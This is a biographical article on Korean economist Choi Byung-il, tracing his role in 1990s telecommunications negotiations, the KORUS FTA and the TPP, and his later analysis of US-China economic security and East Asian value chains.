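# Choi Byung-il: a career from Korean trade negotiations to economic security

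## Education and the telecommunications negotiations, 1982–1997

Choi Byung-il (최병일, also written Byung-il Choi) is a South Korean economist who negotiated telecommunications agreements for his government in the 1990s and afterwards taught at Ewha Womans University in Seoul. Today his name appears more often in debates about the technology rivalry between the United States and China, in which both governments use export controls, subsidies and restrictions on firms to compete over semiconductors, AI and other advanced technologies. When his career began, governments were mostly removing such barriers.

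A free trade agreement (FTA) is a treaty in which two or more countries remove most tariffs and other barriers to trade with each other. The World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, is the body in which member governments negotiate common trade rules and settle disputes about them. Economic security means treating trade, technology and supply chains as matters of national security.

### An economist at a telecommunications institute

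Choi earned a BA from Seoul National University in 1982 and won a Korean government scholarship for overseas study the same year. At Yale he completed an MA in economics in 1984 and a PhD in 1989. Between the two degrees he spent a year as a visiting scholar at Berkeley (1986–1987) and another at Stanford (1987–1988). These dates come from *Byung-il Choi*, the fullest profile of him, on the website of Bae, Kim & Lee, the law firm he now advises. Neither that profile nor the shorter ones by other institutions include the subject of his dissertation.

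In 1989 Choi joined the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), which studies telecommunications policy, as a senior research fellow, and he stayed until 1997. He also advised the Minister of Communications from 1991 to 1994. According to Bae, Kim & Lee, in these years he drafted policy to bring competition into the Korean telephone industry and prepared strategy for talks with foreign governments that wanted the industry opened to their own companies. The negotiations show that these two tasks overlapped a good deal.

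### The Korea–US talks

Through the 1980s the state operator, the Korea Telecommunications Authority (later Korea Telecom, or KT), had the exclusive right to provide telephone service. Lee and Lie (2003), in *Korea's Telecom Services Reform through Trade Negotiations*, write that the country was so short of lines that laying more took priority over every other policy aim. The operator did not reach its target of one telephone per household until 1988. Lee and Lie were themselves KISDI fellows, so they were writing from inside the institute.

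In February 1989 the United States named Korea a "priority foreign country" in telecommunications under its 1988 trade act. This designation requires the US Trade Representative (USTR) to seek a bilateral agreement and to take action if the talks fail, as USTR's *Identification of Korea as a Priority Foreign Country in Telecommunications Trade* (1996) explained when Korea was designated a second time. The United States mainly wanted access to Korea's markets for mobile telephony and value-added services. Value-added services, such as e-mail and online databases, use a computer to store or process the customer's data as it crosses the network, while basic services carry calls or messages unchanged.

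The first substantial result was the *Korea Record Of Understanding On Telecommunications* of 15 February 1990, which covers services, government procurement, technical standards and tariffs. Korea agreed to lift its investment restrictions on simple database and data-processing services by 1 July 1990. It also accepted the principle that state bodies, including KT, would stop favouring domestic suppliers when buying telecommunications equipment, although KT had until 1 January 1993 to apply this to network equipment. Several passages in the document are in square brackets, which usually mark wording that the two sides had not settled.

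Ownership came to the fore a year later, in the *Korea Record Of Understanding On Telecommunications* (1991). Companies with nationwide networks, which Korea called general service providers, stayed closed to foreign investors and could keep voice telephony to themselves. New companies in limited fields such as mobile telephony could take foreign investment of up to one third. Value-added suppliers, which leased their lines from the network owners, could have foreign partners holding just under half of a joint venture. Korea promised to drop that last limit by 1 January 1994 for everything except data transmission; the American delegation wanted it gone two years earlier, with no exception. Lee and Lie read the whole classification as a strategy, with each class of company opened about as far as the outside pressure on it required. (KISDI turns up in the 1991 record too, as an example of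 the research institutes that the central government supported and allowed to share leased lines for voice calls.)

The main agreement, the US–Korea Understanding on Telecommunications, followed on 17 February 1992. According to the US Commerce Department's guide *KOREA*, it covered value-added services, joint ventures, leased circuits, safeguards for competition, equipment approval, procurement and tariffs.

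Choi's profiles differ on how long he took part in the negotiations. Jackson (2014), in *Byung-il Choi*, an interview for the Salzburg Global Seminar, and the Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank, both give 1990 to 1992, while Bae, Kim & Lee gives 1990 to 1994. Both could be right, because contacts continued after the signing. In October 1992, 오재건 (Oh Jae-geon, 1992), in *先進國의 GATT UR 교섭에서의 電氣通信政策*, an article on telecommunications policy in the Uruguay Round, reported that the two governments had met six times and had extended the talks by a year, with the pressure now on wireless services. Hyun (1993), in *Korea Letter On Telecommunications Procurement*, shows that Korea's ambassador in Washington was still reporting on the agreement's terms in March 1993. The 1994 date may therefore include follow-up work that the 1992 date leaves out, but this is a guess based on the dates. The 1991 record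 refers to "delegations" and gives no names.

### The Uruguay Round

The bilateral talks took place alongside the much larger Uruguay Round (1986–1994), in which members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, set out to write rules for services as well as goods. According to Bae, Kim & Lee, Choi was in the Korean delegation on services from 1990 to 1993. Korea and the United States linked the two negotiations in the 1990 record, agreeing to resume bilateral talks if the round had not produced an adequate telecommunications agreement by the end of that year.

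Value-added services were a major item here too, and Oh noted that Korea had submitted its telecommunications offer by October 1992. Korea had already promised the Americans most of what it could give in that field. At home, it had let second companies offer international calls and regional companies offer paging, but the state kept control. Officials approved every tariff in advance and held the price gap between the old operator and the newcomer constant, wide enough to secure the newcomer a share of the market but narrow enough to protect the incumbent. Lee and Lie call this managed competition and point out that it guaranteed excessive profits to anyone who held a licence.

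The round produced the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Its telecommunications annex required each member to give foreign suppliers access to public networks on "reasonable and non-discriminatory terms" for any service it had agreed to open (text reproduced in CAREC Institute, 2023). A foreign database company, for instance, could insist that KT lease it lines. The annex did not require Korea to let anyone compete with KT in carrying telephone calls.

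That question was still open when the round closed in December 1993, and governments gave themselves until 30 April 1996 to answer it. According to Lee and Lie, this was when officials in Seoul stopped believing they could arrange the market as they liked. A second reform in July 1994 merged the two classes of network company into one and led to a second long-distance operator, Dacom, in March 1995. Foreigners still could not own any part of a wired network.

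### The WTO basic telecommunications negotiations

The next talks therefore covered ordinary telephone service and the networks that carry it, which were the core of the monopoly. Profiles of Choi describe him as Korea's chief negotiator from 1994 to 1997.

The United States wanted binding promises of market access from the fast-growing Asian economies but did not think it was getting them. By April 1996 the talks had produced 34 offers covering 48 governments. The Americans judged these insufficient for an agreement, and the participants moved the deadline to 15 February 1997. Gregson (1996), in *USTR FRUSTRATED OVER DELAY IN OPENING ASIAN TELECOM MARKETS*, reported that in October the deputy US trade representative, Jeffrey Lang, complained that Argentina, Brazil and Hungary had offered more than any WTO member in Asia. According to ITCILO's *The WTO Negotiations on Basic Telecommunications*,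 the final count was 69 governments, and their markets and those of the other participants generated more than 91 percent of the world's telecommunications revenue in 1995.

What they agreed on is not a treaty in the ordinary sense. Noam and Drake, in *The 1997 WTO Agreement on Telecommunications*, stress that it consists of 55 national schedules attached to the GATS (the European Commission negotiated for all the EU's member states, hence fewer schedules than governments). It works in layers:

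- The general duties of the GATS apply to every member. A government must treat suppliers from all WTO members equally well and must publish the rules that affect them. The ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, gives the example of connection to the basic network, which a government may not offer to one member's companies on better terms than another's.
- In its schedule each government lists the services it will open, the limits it keeps (a cap on foreign shareholding, say) and the dates on which those limits loosen. Other members can hold it to the list.
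- Many governments, Korea among them, also wrote a common set of regulatory principles into their schedules. This "Reference Paper" deals with the ways in which a former monopolist can shut out rivals that are legally free to enter, for example by refusing to connect their calls.

In the 2014 interview, Choi said the aim of the last layer was equal access to the facilities of the dominant company in each national market. Without that access a licence is worth little, because a new telephone company cannot sell a service that doesn't reach KT's customers.

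Negotiators also had to decide whether commitments in the schedules should be tied to particular technologies. Choi recalled that at the outset, which he dated to January 1995, they did not know which technologies would prevail, and that "nobody could see smartphones in 15 years". The World Wide Web did not exist when governments first discussed telecommunications in the Uruguay Round, according to *Global Telecommunications Rules* in Issues in Science and Technology. Choi said the negotiators therefore adopted a "technology neutral" principle, under which the agreement would neither impede later inventions nor favour one technology over another. A commitment to open voice telephony then applies whether a company uses copper wire, radio or satellite, unless the government has written an exception into its schedule. Korea wrote one that set a lower cap on any single shareholder's stake in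 wired networks than in wireless ones.

Choi said the talks took three years because countries were introducing competition at different speeds. A government ending a monopoly must first set a transparent rule for choosing the new entrants, which is politically sensitive when many companies hope for a licence, and then build a regulatory system. He said the WTO talks gave this work "a critical impetus" but domestic politics set a limit, and he thought it remarkable that the talks had needed only one extension.

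Korea's record fits that account and adds a more self-interested reason for delay. The government issued 27 new licences in 1996 and chose nine more companies in June 1997. Lee and Lie say that one motive for the 1997 reform was to fill the market with domestic companies before foreigners could enter. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish slow regulatory work from protection of local firms, which may be why American officials had so little patience with the delay.

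Korea made its final commitments on 14 February 1997, a day before the deadline. The table compares the new ceilings on total foreign ownership with the earlier ones, using the 1991 record and the figures in Lee and Lie.

| Type of company | Reform of 1990–1994 | Reform of 1994–1997 | WTO commitment to end of 2000 | WTO commitment from 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wired networks other than KT | closed | closed | 33% | 49% |
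| Wireless networks | one third | one third | 33% | 49% |
| Korea Telecom | closed | closed | 20% | 33% |
| Resale of voice calls | closed | closed | 49% (from 1999) | 100% |
| Value-added services | under 50%, rising to 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No foreign investor could gain a majority of any company with its own network, so Lee and Lie concede that the schedule could look insufficient. They put more weight on two other changes. Korea stopped requiring companies to wait for a government invitation before applying for a licence, and it legalised the resale of voice calls, which let newcomers compete on price without building a network. The schedule also set only minimum commitments, which Korea could exceed. Korea wanted foreign capital after the financial crisis of 1997–1998, so it raised the limit on foreign ownership of network companies other than KT to 49 percent in July 1999, eighteen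 months early.

The United States kept up its bilateral pressure during the WTO talks, including through the USTR designation of 1996. After a year of negotiation with the Americans, the Korean ministry issued its *Information and Communication Policy Statement for the Realization of an Information Society* on 14 July 1997. The statement repeated the WTO ownership limits for network companies and, according to the Commerce Department's summary, affirmed that private companies should buy equipment on commercial grounds, wherever it was made.

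### The evidence for his role

Government documents and Lee and Lie's study record the terms of these agreements, but Choi's part in them is much less well documented. The title of chief negotiator appears in profiles by the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, the Asan Institute and the conference series NordTalks, in *Byung-il Choi*, and in the introduction to Jackson's interview. These sources are not all independent, since the Asan and Salzburg texts share whole phrases and probably go back to one biographical note. NordTalks also credits him with contributing to Korea–EU telecommunications agreements, but the only European work on the law firm's longer list is research on strategy for procurement talks with the European Community.

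Before a high-level meeting in Geneva in November 1996, Korea's Ministry of Information and Communication (정보통신부, 1996) announced a delegation of officials in *WTO 기본통신협상 고위급회의 참가* and named only Seo Young-gil (서영길), the ministry's head of international cooperation. This does not refute the profiles of Choi, because a ministry official may well lead the delegation at a formal meeting while a specialist from a research institute does most of the bargaining. But it means the title rests on biographical notes and Choi's own recollections, in which he calls the negotiators "we".

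In 1996, while Choi was negotiating for Korea over foreign entry into its telecommunications market, he also argued in print that Korea should allow it. *Restructuring the Korean telecommunications market* (Cho, Choi and Choi, 1996) called competition in the sector "an unfinished agenda" and listed remaining tasks that included the privatisation of KT, an independent regulator and the opening of basic services to foreign investment. Choi returned to the subject the next year in *Political economy of telecommunications market opening in Korea* (Choi, 1997), whose subtitle refers to an "interplay of domestic and foreign interests".

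The record again only partly supports the profile's account of his work in APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies. Bae, Kim & Lee write that he proposed the Asia Pacific Information Infrastructure, a plan to narrow the digital divide within the region, and helped with the ministerial meeting that took it up in Seoul on 29–30 May 1995. APEC's official account (1995) confirms the meeting and the plan, with five objectives and ten principles. It credits President Kim Young Sam with the idea of the meeting and does not mention Choi, though such accounts seldom name the advisers behind a proposal. From 1996 until he left KISDI for Ewha in 1997, Choi chaired a steering group on business facilitation in APEC's telecommunications working group.

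## Ewha, free trade agreements and a business think tank, 1997–2017

In 1997 Choi moved from KISDI to Ewha Womans University as a founding member of its Graduate School of International Studies. According to Bae, Kim & Lee, he directed the Institute for International Trade and Cooperation from 2005 to 2011 and was dean of the school from 2007 to 2011. He was also a visiting professor at George Washington University (2004), Grinnell College (2011) and Ghent University (2014–2016).

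Choi and Roger Fisher, the Harvard law professor who co-wrote the negotiation manual *Getting to Yes*, introduced "win-win" negotiation training in Korea for government and business leaders. Fisher taught negotiators to ask what the other side needs instead of trading fixed demands. In 2004 Choi published *Success and Failure of the Korean Trade Negotiations*, which won him a Korean Academy of Arts and Sciences award, according to the Asan Institute. The subtitle, "From Rice to Screen Quota", refers to two issues on which domestic politics left Korean negotiators little room to concede. The screen quota required cinemas to show Korean films on at least 146 days a year.

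He has been president of three academic societies: the Korea Association for Negotiation Studies (2007–2008), the Korean Association of Trade and Industry Studies (2017) and the Korea International Economic Association (2019). He also advised governments of the left and the right. He sat on the foreign ministry's policy advisory committee (2006–2010), the National Economic Advisory Council, which advises the president (2011–2013), a task force on FTAs (2011–2014) and the Trade Talks Advisory Council (2016–2018). The Shanghai Forum's profile *CHOI Byung-il* also lists a seat on a council for inter-Korean relations, without giving dates.

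### The dispute over the KORUS FTA

In early February 2006 South Korea and the United States announced that they would negotiate a free trade agreement, the KORUS FTA. That June, Lim (2006) wrote in *KORUS FTA* that the launch had surprised many Koreans, who found it puzzling at best and at worst an abrupt about-face by President Roh Moo-hyun, whose supporters included labour unions and farmers. Roh gave strategic as well as economic reasons. *South Korea-U.S. Economic Relations and Bilateral Free Trade Negotiations* (2010), from the U.S.-Korea Institute at SAIS, quotes him saying that an agreement would raise Korea's status as a middle power and keep the United States in the region as a counterbalance to China and Japan.

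Supporters and opponents then competed to publish books, according to *韓米FTA*, a Japanese study of the agreement. Choi published *The KORUS FTA: Against the All Odds* (2006), a best-seller. That year he also began leading a group of scholars who exchanged ideas on negotiating strategy and results. The law firm calls the group Free Trade Academia and dates his presidency to 2006–2012. A later profile by the Asan Institute, from about 2018, describes him as founder and president of "Professors for Free Trade". The two names probably translate the same Korean name, but if so, one of the profiles has the dates wrong.

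Choi advised the government on this agreement but did not negotiate it. Kim Jong-hoon led the Korean team, and when Kim lectured at Ewha in May 2007, Choi gave the opening remarks as dean, as Yu Jeong-eun (유정은, 2007) reported in *Negotiator lectures on the Korea-U.S. FTA*. According to Bae, Kim & Lee, Choi worked for the ministries on the negotiations, the review of their results, the strategy for ratification and the design of trade adjustment assistance, which is aid for companies and workers that lose out to imports. He was also campaigning for the agreement in public while he advised on it. His trade institute and a faculty research group held a symposium on the agreement, which he opened. Ewha Voice's *Symposium Held on the Korea-US FTA* (2007) gives the event's title as "Korea-US FTA: a Strategy for Korea's Advancement", which suggests it was not neutral.

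The main opposition was a coalition of more than 300 unions, farmers' groups and other organisations, which put its case to the US Congress in *Understanding the Korea-U.S. Free Trade Agreement* (2007), by the Korean Alliance Against KorUS FTA. It complained first about procedure. The government had held a single public hearing, shortly before the announcement, and had accepted four American preconditions without public debate: suspending regulations on medicines, easing emission rules for imported American cars, resuming beef imports and halving the screen quota to 73 days. The alliance's main objections to the content were these:

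- Korean farm output would fall by 45 percent, and about half the country's farmers would lose their livelihoods.
- Longer patents and higher prices for new medicines would burden the public health insurance system.
- Foreign investors could bring claims against the Korean government before an international tribunal. The alliance feared that this procedure, investor-state dispute settlement (ISDS), would discourage environmental and other regulation.

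Some criticism came from people who had worked for Roh. Chung Tae-in, his former secretary for the national economy, attributed the project partly to the president's impatience to leave an achievement behind, according to *韓米FTAを巡る各界の反応*, a Japanese account of Korean reactions.

Choi conceded much of the complaint about procedure. In *Whither the KORUS FTA* (2011), a paper for the Korea Economic Institute in Washington, he wrote that only a few people in the administration knew of Roh's decision to start talks, because Roh foresaw how his own supporters would react. He also described the moves on beef and the screen quota as concessions to persuade a reluctant United States to negotiate. Talks on an investment treaty had already broken down over the quota under Roh's predecessor, Kim Dae-jung.

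Choi argued that Korea, whose trade equaled about 90 percent of its GDP, was slowly losing market share in the United States as its wages rose and emerging economies caught up. He said the agreement would improve Korea's access to the US market and attract American investment, particularly in legal, accounting and communications services. He accepted that Korea could not conclude a meaningful agreement with any large economy without a plan for its farmers.

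Choi also supported the KORUS FTA for strategic reasons. China had overtaken the United States as Korea's largest trade and investment partner, and he wanted the agreement to slow Korea's rapid integration with China. He expected it to give Korea leverage too, because other governments would fear losing Korean customers to the Americans. His examples were the EU's approach to Korea about its own agreement, new interest among Chinese leaders and calls in Japan to resume talks suspended in 2004. Brookings' *The EU-Korea FTA* supports the European example. It confirms that the EU proposed the agreement one month after the KORUS talks ended in April 2007, and suggests that fear of losing trade may have prompted the proposal.

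Choi was less persuasive about the protesters. He attributed their campaign mainly to anti-Americanism and pointed out that nobody had mounted a similar one against the EU agreement. But the EU agreement did not include ISDS, so critics had one less major reason to oppose it. In *Whither the TPP* (2016), he replied that investment treaties had contained ISDS for more than half a century. This shows that ISDS was not new, but it does not address the fear that it discourages regulation. He then called this kind of opposition "purely ideological" and described those who held it as immune to logic and data, even though they were objecting to a specific clause.

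### Delay and renegotiation

The governments signed the agreement in June 2007, but neither legislature ratified it for four years. In Washington, the Democrats and the United Auto Workers objected to the provisions on cars. Choi proposed a way to end the deadlock in a 2009 book in Korean, *Cacophony to Chorus* (apparently the one he cites elsewhere as *The KORUS FTA at the Crossroads*). He made much the same argument in English in *Whither the KORUS FTA* (2011), a Korea Economic Institute paper. He seems to have written the paper in early 2010, since he counts two years and nine months from the signing, but the institute's web page dates it 25 May 2011, by which time part of it was out of date.

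Korea had agreed to drop its 8 percent tariff on cars immediately. The United States would drop its 2.5 percent tariff at once on cars with engines below 3,000 cc and after three years on larger ones, and could restore it if Korea broke its promises on cars. Choi thought this answered every American concern about access. He blamed American carmakers for their poor sales in Korea, noting that between 2000 and 2007 imports grew ninefold for German cars and eighteenfold for Japanese cars, but only fivefold for American cars. The comparison is fair because all three were selling into the same market, but it does not prove that the market was open. Growth from a tiny base produces large multiples, and in 2009 imported cars of every origin still had only 7 percent of the market.

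He argued that reopening the text would also breach good faith. Negotiators trade a concession in one sector for a gain in another, so a government that reopens one chapter after signing upsets the balance of the rest. Congress had also agreed to vote on the whole agreement without amendments. If Washington insisted, Seoul would have to make its own demands, and the domestic quarrel would start again.

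Korean politicians were divided over what to do in the meantime. In *한미FTA 재협상가능성과 비준전망* (2009), an article on the prospects for renegotiation and ratification, Choi described one camp that wanted Korea to ratify first and another that wanted to wait for the Americans. In the later paper he favoured ratifying first. He argued that once the National Assembly had voted, no Korean government could survive asking it to vote again on a revised text, so American politicians would have to accept the agreement as it was or reject it. To the objection that Korea would lose its flexibility, he replied that "becoming inflexible is precisely the key". This strategy works only if the other side believes Korea cannot reopen the text and wants the agreement enough to accept it, and he did not say what Korea should do if Congress rejected it.

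Korea did not ratify first. On 3 December 2010, after what the Congressional Research Service (2011) calls "arduous negotiations and missed deadlines", the two governments reached a new deal that revised the car provisions. Korean opponents took their case to Washington the following month. The *Joint Statement of Korean lawmakers, labor unions, farmers and civil society groups* (2011), from the Korean Alliance Against the Korea-US FTA, says they were shocked that many American politicians saw the agreement as a gift to Korea. Both countries nevertheless ratified it in 2011, and it came into force in 2012. Choi had warned that renegotiation would open "a Pandora's box", but by 2016 he described it as a "surgical attempt" to reduce opposition and used it as a model for how other agreements might survive.

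### The Korea Economic Research Institute

From 2011 to 2014 Choi was president of the Korea Economic Research Institute (KERI), the think tank of the Federation of Korean Industries. The federation represents the country's largest conglomerates, so KERI had an interest in the policies it proposed. For most of this time Choi also held his seats on the president's economic council and the FTA task force.

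It was a difficult time to speak for big business. The Council on Foreign Relations reported in *How Shift South Korean Attitudes and Electoral Politics May Trip KORUS FTA* (2011) that South Koreans had come to think since the 2008 financial crisis that neoliberal policies had failed. In the 2012 presidential election, both main candidates promised "economic democratisation", a programme to curb the conglomerates. Its supporters said that founding families controlled whole groups of companies through chains of shareholdings while owning only a small part of the stock, and that the groups used their size to squeeze suppliers. Business organisations replied that new restrictions would discourage investment. The critics objected more to the conglomerates and the lobby behind KERI than to any particular proposal of Choi's.

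Bae, Kim & Lee credits him with promoting inclusive growth, a sustainable welfare state, entrepreneurship and a "Big Bang" in services. The firm gives these only as headings, without explaining how much welfare he wanted, who would pay for it or where he stood on the shareholding rules. It also says the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences elected him an international fellow for this work, though its own list dates the fellowship from 2023, nine years after he left KERI. His book *A Nation Haunted by the Top 1%*, on rebuilding the Korean economy, came out in 2014, during the debate over inequality.

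The services proposal is the clearest of them, because Choi explained it to Jackson in June 2014. Korea, Japan and China were all strong in manufacturing and comparatively weak in services, and Korean growth had slowed to 3 or 4 percent a year. Choi wanted sweeping reforms that would let young people test ideas and turn them into businesses, and he blamed the delay in reform partly on a lack of political will. The competition rules would determine whether opening services helped new companies or conglomerates looking for new markets.

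### Japan and the TPP

In 2013 Japan joined the United States and other Pacific countries in negotiating a trade agreement, the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), and Choi began pressing Korea to follow. That November, as president of KERI, he sat on a panel whose topics included when Korea should join, according to the Seoul National University programme *글로벌 FTA경쟁체제에서의 한국의 과제와 전략* (2013).

Choi told Jackson that within a decade Korea had gone from having no FTAs to being the most active country in the field. He argued that the KORUS FTA, and the EU agreement it made possible, gave Korean exporters an edge over Japanese ones, but that this edge would disappear if Japan succeeded in its negotiations with both the TPP countries and the EU. He said he had urged the government to take the TPP seriously as soon as Japan joined the talks, but "the officials hesitated and wasted time".

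Other researchers support the first half of this. Rozman (2014), in *Introduction*, summarises work by the Japanese scholar Takashi Terada, who found that Korea's American and European trade agreements had pushed Japan towards the TPP. Brookings' *The high stakes of TPP ratification* adds that Japan's entry tripled the gains the United States could expect from the agreement.

It is harder to say whether Korea should have joined at once. Choi himself mentioned a rival view, that Seoul should finish its agreement with China first. Korea also had, or would soon have, agreements with every TPP member except Japan and Mexico, so joining would mainly have meant free trade with Japan, its direct competitor in cars and machinery. A 2016 commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA) lists that competition and public fatigue with FTAs among the obstacles to Korean membership.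 However, Solís (2016), in *South Korea's Fateful Decision on the Trans-Pacific Partnership*, expected membership to strengthen Korea's position in its talks with China and Japan, simplify its complicated set of separate agreements and bring it closer to the United States.

Choi returned to the comparison in *Reversed Asymmetry in Japan's and Korea's FTAs* (Choi and Oh, 2017), which examines the TPP negotiations, Japan's agreement with Australia and Korea's with China. In the 2000s Korea had been much readier than Japan to make agreements with large economies and farm exporters. Choi and Oh found that the roles had reversed by the time of these three cases, as Japan had substantially opened its heavily protected farm sector while Korea had become more protective. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of leadership from that of the choice of partner, but they count against the idea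 that Japanese farm politics made such agreements impossible. In the 2016 paper Choi gave much of the credit to Prime Minister Shinzo Abe, who wanted both economic reform and a closer alliance against a rising China.

The interest in regional agreements came from a loss of patience with the WTO. Its members negotiated under the "single undertaking", which treats all issues as one package and makes nothing final until every member has accepted the whole. Choi told Jackson that this was "wisdom of the 20th century" and that governments would go elsewhere for market access if the WTO kept to it. He doubted that 160 members could agree on data flows unless a critical mass already shared a view. This fits his own experience with the 1997 telecommunications agreement, which covered a single sector and only the governments willing to make commitments in it.

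### A model of ratification

Twelve governments signed the TPP in February 2016, without Korea. It could take effect only if all twelve ratified it or, after two years, if at least six members with 85 percent of the group's combined GDP had done so. The United States accounted for 62 percent and Japan for 17, so either could block it. In *Whither the TPP*, Choi asked whether and when the US Congress would approve it.

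He models ratification as a contest between two forces. *P*, the strength of protectionism, rises until an election and then falls, as politicians who opposed the agreement for the sake of the campaign change sides. *G*, the strength of what he calls globalism, rises as the government steps up its case for the agreement. The right moment to ask for a vote is *T\**, when *G* overtakes *P*. A government can bring *T\** forward by raising *G* or lowering *P*. If *P* stays above *G* for a president's whole term, *T\** does not exist and the agreement fails.

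How far a government can lower *P* depends on who the opponents are. Choi grouped them using a classification from his 2006 book. Workers and companies that face import competition may accept adjustment assistance. Politicians and businesses that favour trade but dislike the terms may accept the agreement after a side letter or a revision. Those who believe the agreement gives capital power over public policy will keep opposing it.

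Choi does not measure either force, so the model cannot produce a date. He uses it to interpret American politics, arguing that *P* rose and *G* fell between NAFTA, the North American agreement of the 1990s, and the KORUS FTA, and again between the KORUS FTA and the TPP. Both presidential candidates opposed the TPP in 2016. Economists had also become less willing to promise that trade would create better jobs than it destroyed. Choi cites an estimate that Chinese imports caused a quarter of the job losses in American manufacturing between 1990 and 2007. He contrasts this with a study that attributed only 13.4 percent of the losses between 2000 and 2010 to trade, and most of the rest to technology. Although he had campaigned for free trade for ten years, he concedes that even this study put trade's share above 40 percent in furniture and clothing, where workers who lost jobs tended to look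 for new ones in the same shrinking industries.

He concluded that Congress was unlikely to vote in the "lame-duck" session between the November election and the new president's inauguration, and that a long delay was more likely. He expected Hillary Clinton to seek limited changes and then ratify. He was unsure about Donald Trump, and thought Trump might become more cautious if he came to see the agreement's strategic value.

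Congress did not vote, and Trump withdrew the United States in his first week in office, in January 2017. Choi had been right about the lame-duck session, but he had also written that without American ratification the TPP would remain "a document sitting on the table". Instead, the other eleven members revised it and signed a successor, the CPTPP, in March 2018. *Japan in the Driver's Seat* (2020), from the Korea Economic Institute, takes the signing as proof that all eleven were prepared to recommit. Choi had also doubted that Japan would see much reason to follow China into the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, the rival Asian agreement, but Japan and Korea both signed it in 2020.

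His warning to Seoul was about half right. Korea kept its advantage in the United States for longer than he had feared, because the American withdrawal from the TPP left Japan without the access the agreement had promised. It lost its advantage in Europe in 2019, when Japan's agreement with the EU took effect. The decision to stay out of the TPP also proved hard to reverse. Seoul announced its intention to join the CPTPP only in 2021, and a later Asan Institute paper found that it had made no substantial progress since. Korea could have helped write the rules as a founding member, but as a latecomer it would have to accept all of them, with some room to negotiate over timing.

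## From trade war to economic security, 2018–2026

After withdrawing the United States from the TPP, Donald Trump turned to existing US trade agreements. He gave Canada, Mexico and Korea a choice that Choi summed up in *Global Value Chain in East Asia Under "New Normal"* (2020) as "terminate or renegotiate", and Korea renegotiated. Choi published the article "Saving KORUS from Trump" in the journal *Global Asia* in 2018.

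In March 2018 Trump announced tariffs on imported steel under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, a 1962 law that lets a president restrict imports for national security reasons. He threatened to do the same to cars. Trade agreements normally leave governments free to act on security grounds, so a president who called cars a security matter could take back much of what the KORUS FTA had given Korean exporters.

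Choi also published *Northeast Asia in 2030: Forging Ahead or Drifting Away?* in 2018, in which he used the phrase "Globalization without America". A book in Korean on the rivalry itself followed in 2019. He translates its title as *The US-China War: Who Will Rule the World?*, while Bae, Kim & Lee, who count it among his best-sellers, prefer "US-China Competition". In the 2020 paper he cites the book for four claims:

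- China profited from the open American market but did not carry out the reforms it had promised on joining the WTO in 2001.
- Beijing presents its plan "Made in China 2025" as ordinary industrial policy, but the plan depends on subsidies and on discrimination against foreign investors.
- The "Great Firewall", China's system of internet controls, kept American technology companies out while Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent grew. (His list of excluded companies includes Apple, although the same paper discusses Apple's business in China at length.)
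- Neither government took the trade war to the WTO.

The last claim goes too far. Both governments filed WTO complaints in 2018, though neither waited for a ruling before raising tariffs.

### Ideology, technology and institutions

A global value chain divides a product's design, parts and assembly among several countries. In East Asia, the chain for electronics usually ended at a Chinese assembly plant, and the United States was the largest buyer of the finished goods. In the 2020 paper, which covers only technology-intensive products, Choi set out to explain how this arrangement arose and why it was in trouble.

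Choi uses three terms. An *institution* is a set of rules, with a place to enforce them and a forum for negotiating new ones. The WTO is his main example, but he also calls the value chain "a sort of institution". He does not formally define *ideology*, but uses it to mean the belief about trade on which the leading power acts, such as the American conviction after 1945 that free trade brings prosperity. He says *technology* has a dual aspect because the same invention can serve business and national defence.

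Earlier scholars had explained trade institutions by ideology alone. In his 2018 book Choi added technology as a separate cause. In 2020 he decided that this was too simple and proposed three hypotheses about how the two interact:

1. An institution results from the interplay of ideology and technology.
2. When either one changes, the existing institution cannot last.
3. Ideology determines whether the commercial or the military side of a technology matters more.

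He applies them first to the 1990s. Cheap information and communication technology let companies coordinate production across borders. It also had military uses, and during the Cold War the United States and its allies had restricted exports of such technology to communist countries. Their successor scheme, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, also covered information technology, but it was less binding on its members and began when the technology was already widely available. The United States had no serious rival by then and let commercial use of the technology develop freely. Choi therefore calls the technology of that decade a "facilitator" of the value chain.

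He thought the Asian chain had weak foundations. North America and Europe had NAFTA and the EU in addition to the WTO, and their members had similar political systems. East Asia had only the WTO, Americans' expectation that trade would make China more democratic and market-oriented, and China's assurances that its rise would be peaceful.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Beijing began to demand recognition as a great power. At a summit in California in June 2013, Xi Jinping told Barack Obama that the Pacific had room for both countries. Choi treats this as the moment China gave up its policy of keeping a low profile. Washington changed course later, with Trump's 2017 national security strategy, which called China a "revisionist power" and declared that "economic security is national security". In Choi's account, the belief that trade with a different political system promotes peace was giving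 way to the belief that it endangers national security. He argues that digital technology (5G, AI, big data, the Internet of Things and quantum computing) would therefore be a "disruptor" of the value chain.

The years between the two changes are a problem for the second hypothesis. By Choi's own account, the chain suffered little after China's ideology had changed but before America's had. He explains that Obama still believed in engagement with China and left the WTO's core rules alone. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that American beliefs decided the outcome and Chinese beliefs mattered mainly because they provoked a change in Washington. The hypothesis also sets no time limit, so it's hard to say what would count against it.

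The third hypothesis has a different weakness. If ideology alone decides which side of a technology matters, the nature of the technology should make no difference. But Choi also says that digital technology has more security implications than other kinds because states can use it for surveillance, so his explanation probably needs both ideology and the nature of the technology.

### The iPhone, car batteries and Huawei

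He relies on cases and runs no statistical test. The longest case is the iPhone, which Apple designs in California and the Taiwanese company Foxconn assembles in China from parts made all over the world. When Apple chose China, cheap communication solved the problem of supply, and China's WTO membership that of selling the phones in America.

Choi then imagines that Congress bans iPhones from China because of labour conditions at the plant. China could complain to the WTO, where a panel would take at least a year and a half, and the loser would appeal. But the WTO's Appellate Body needs three judges to hear a case and had only one left after December 2019, because the United States had blocked new appointments. China would foresee this and skip the complaint. It might ban American pork on health grounds instead, and a trade war would follow. The same reasoning applies to any two governments,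 because retaliating first is a better option than litigating when neither side can obtain a final ruling.

The Korean case concerns electric-car batteries. Korean manufacturers built plants in China after Beijing signalled that it would subsidise batteries. According to Choi, once the plants were ready, Beijing revised its regulations and the companies could barely sell to carmakers in China, which left the business to local suppliers. He calls this "blatant discrimination". The case is the most direct support for his claim that industrial policy was already breaking up the chain, although he does not name the companies, date the events or cite a source.

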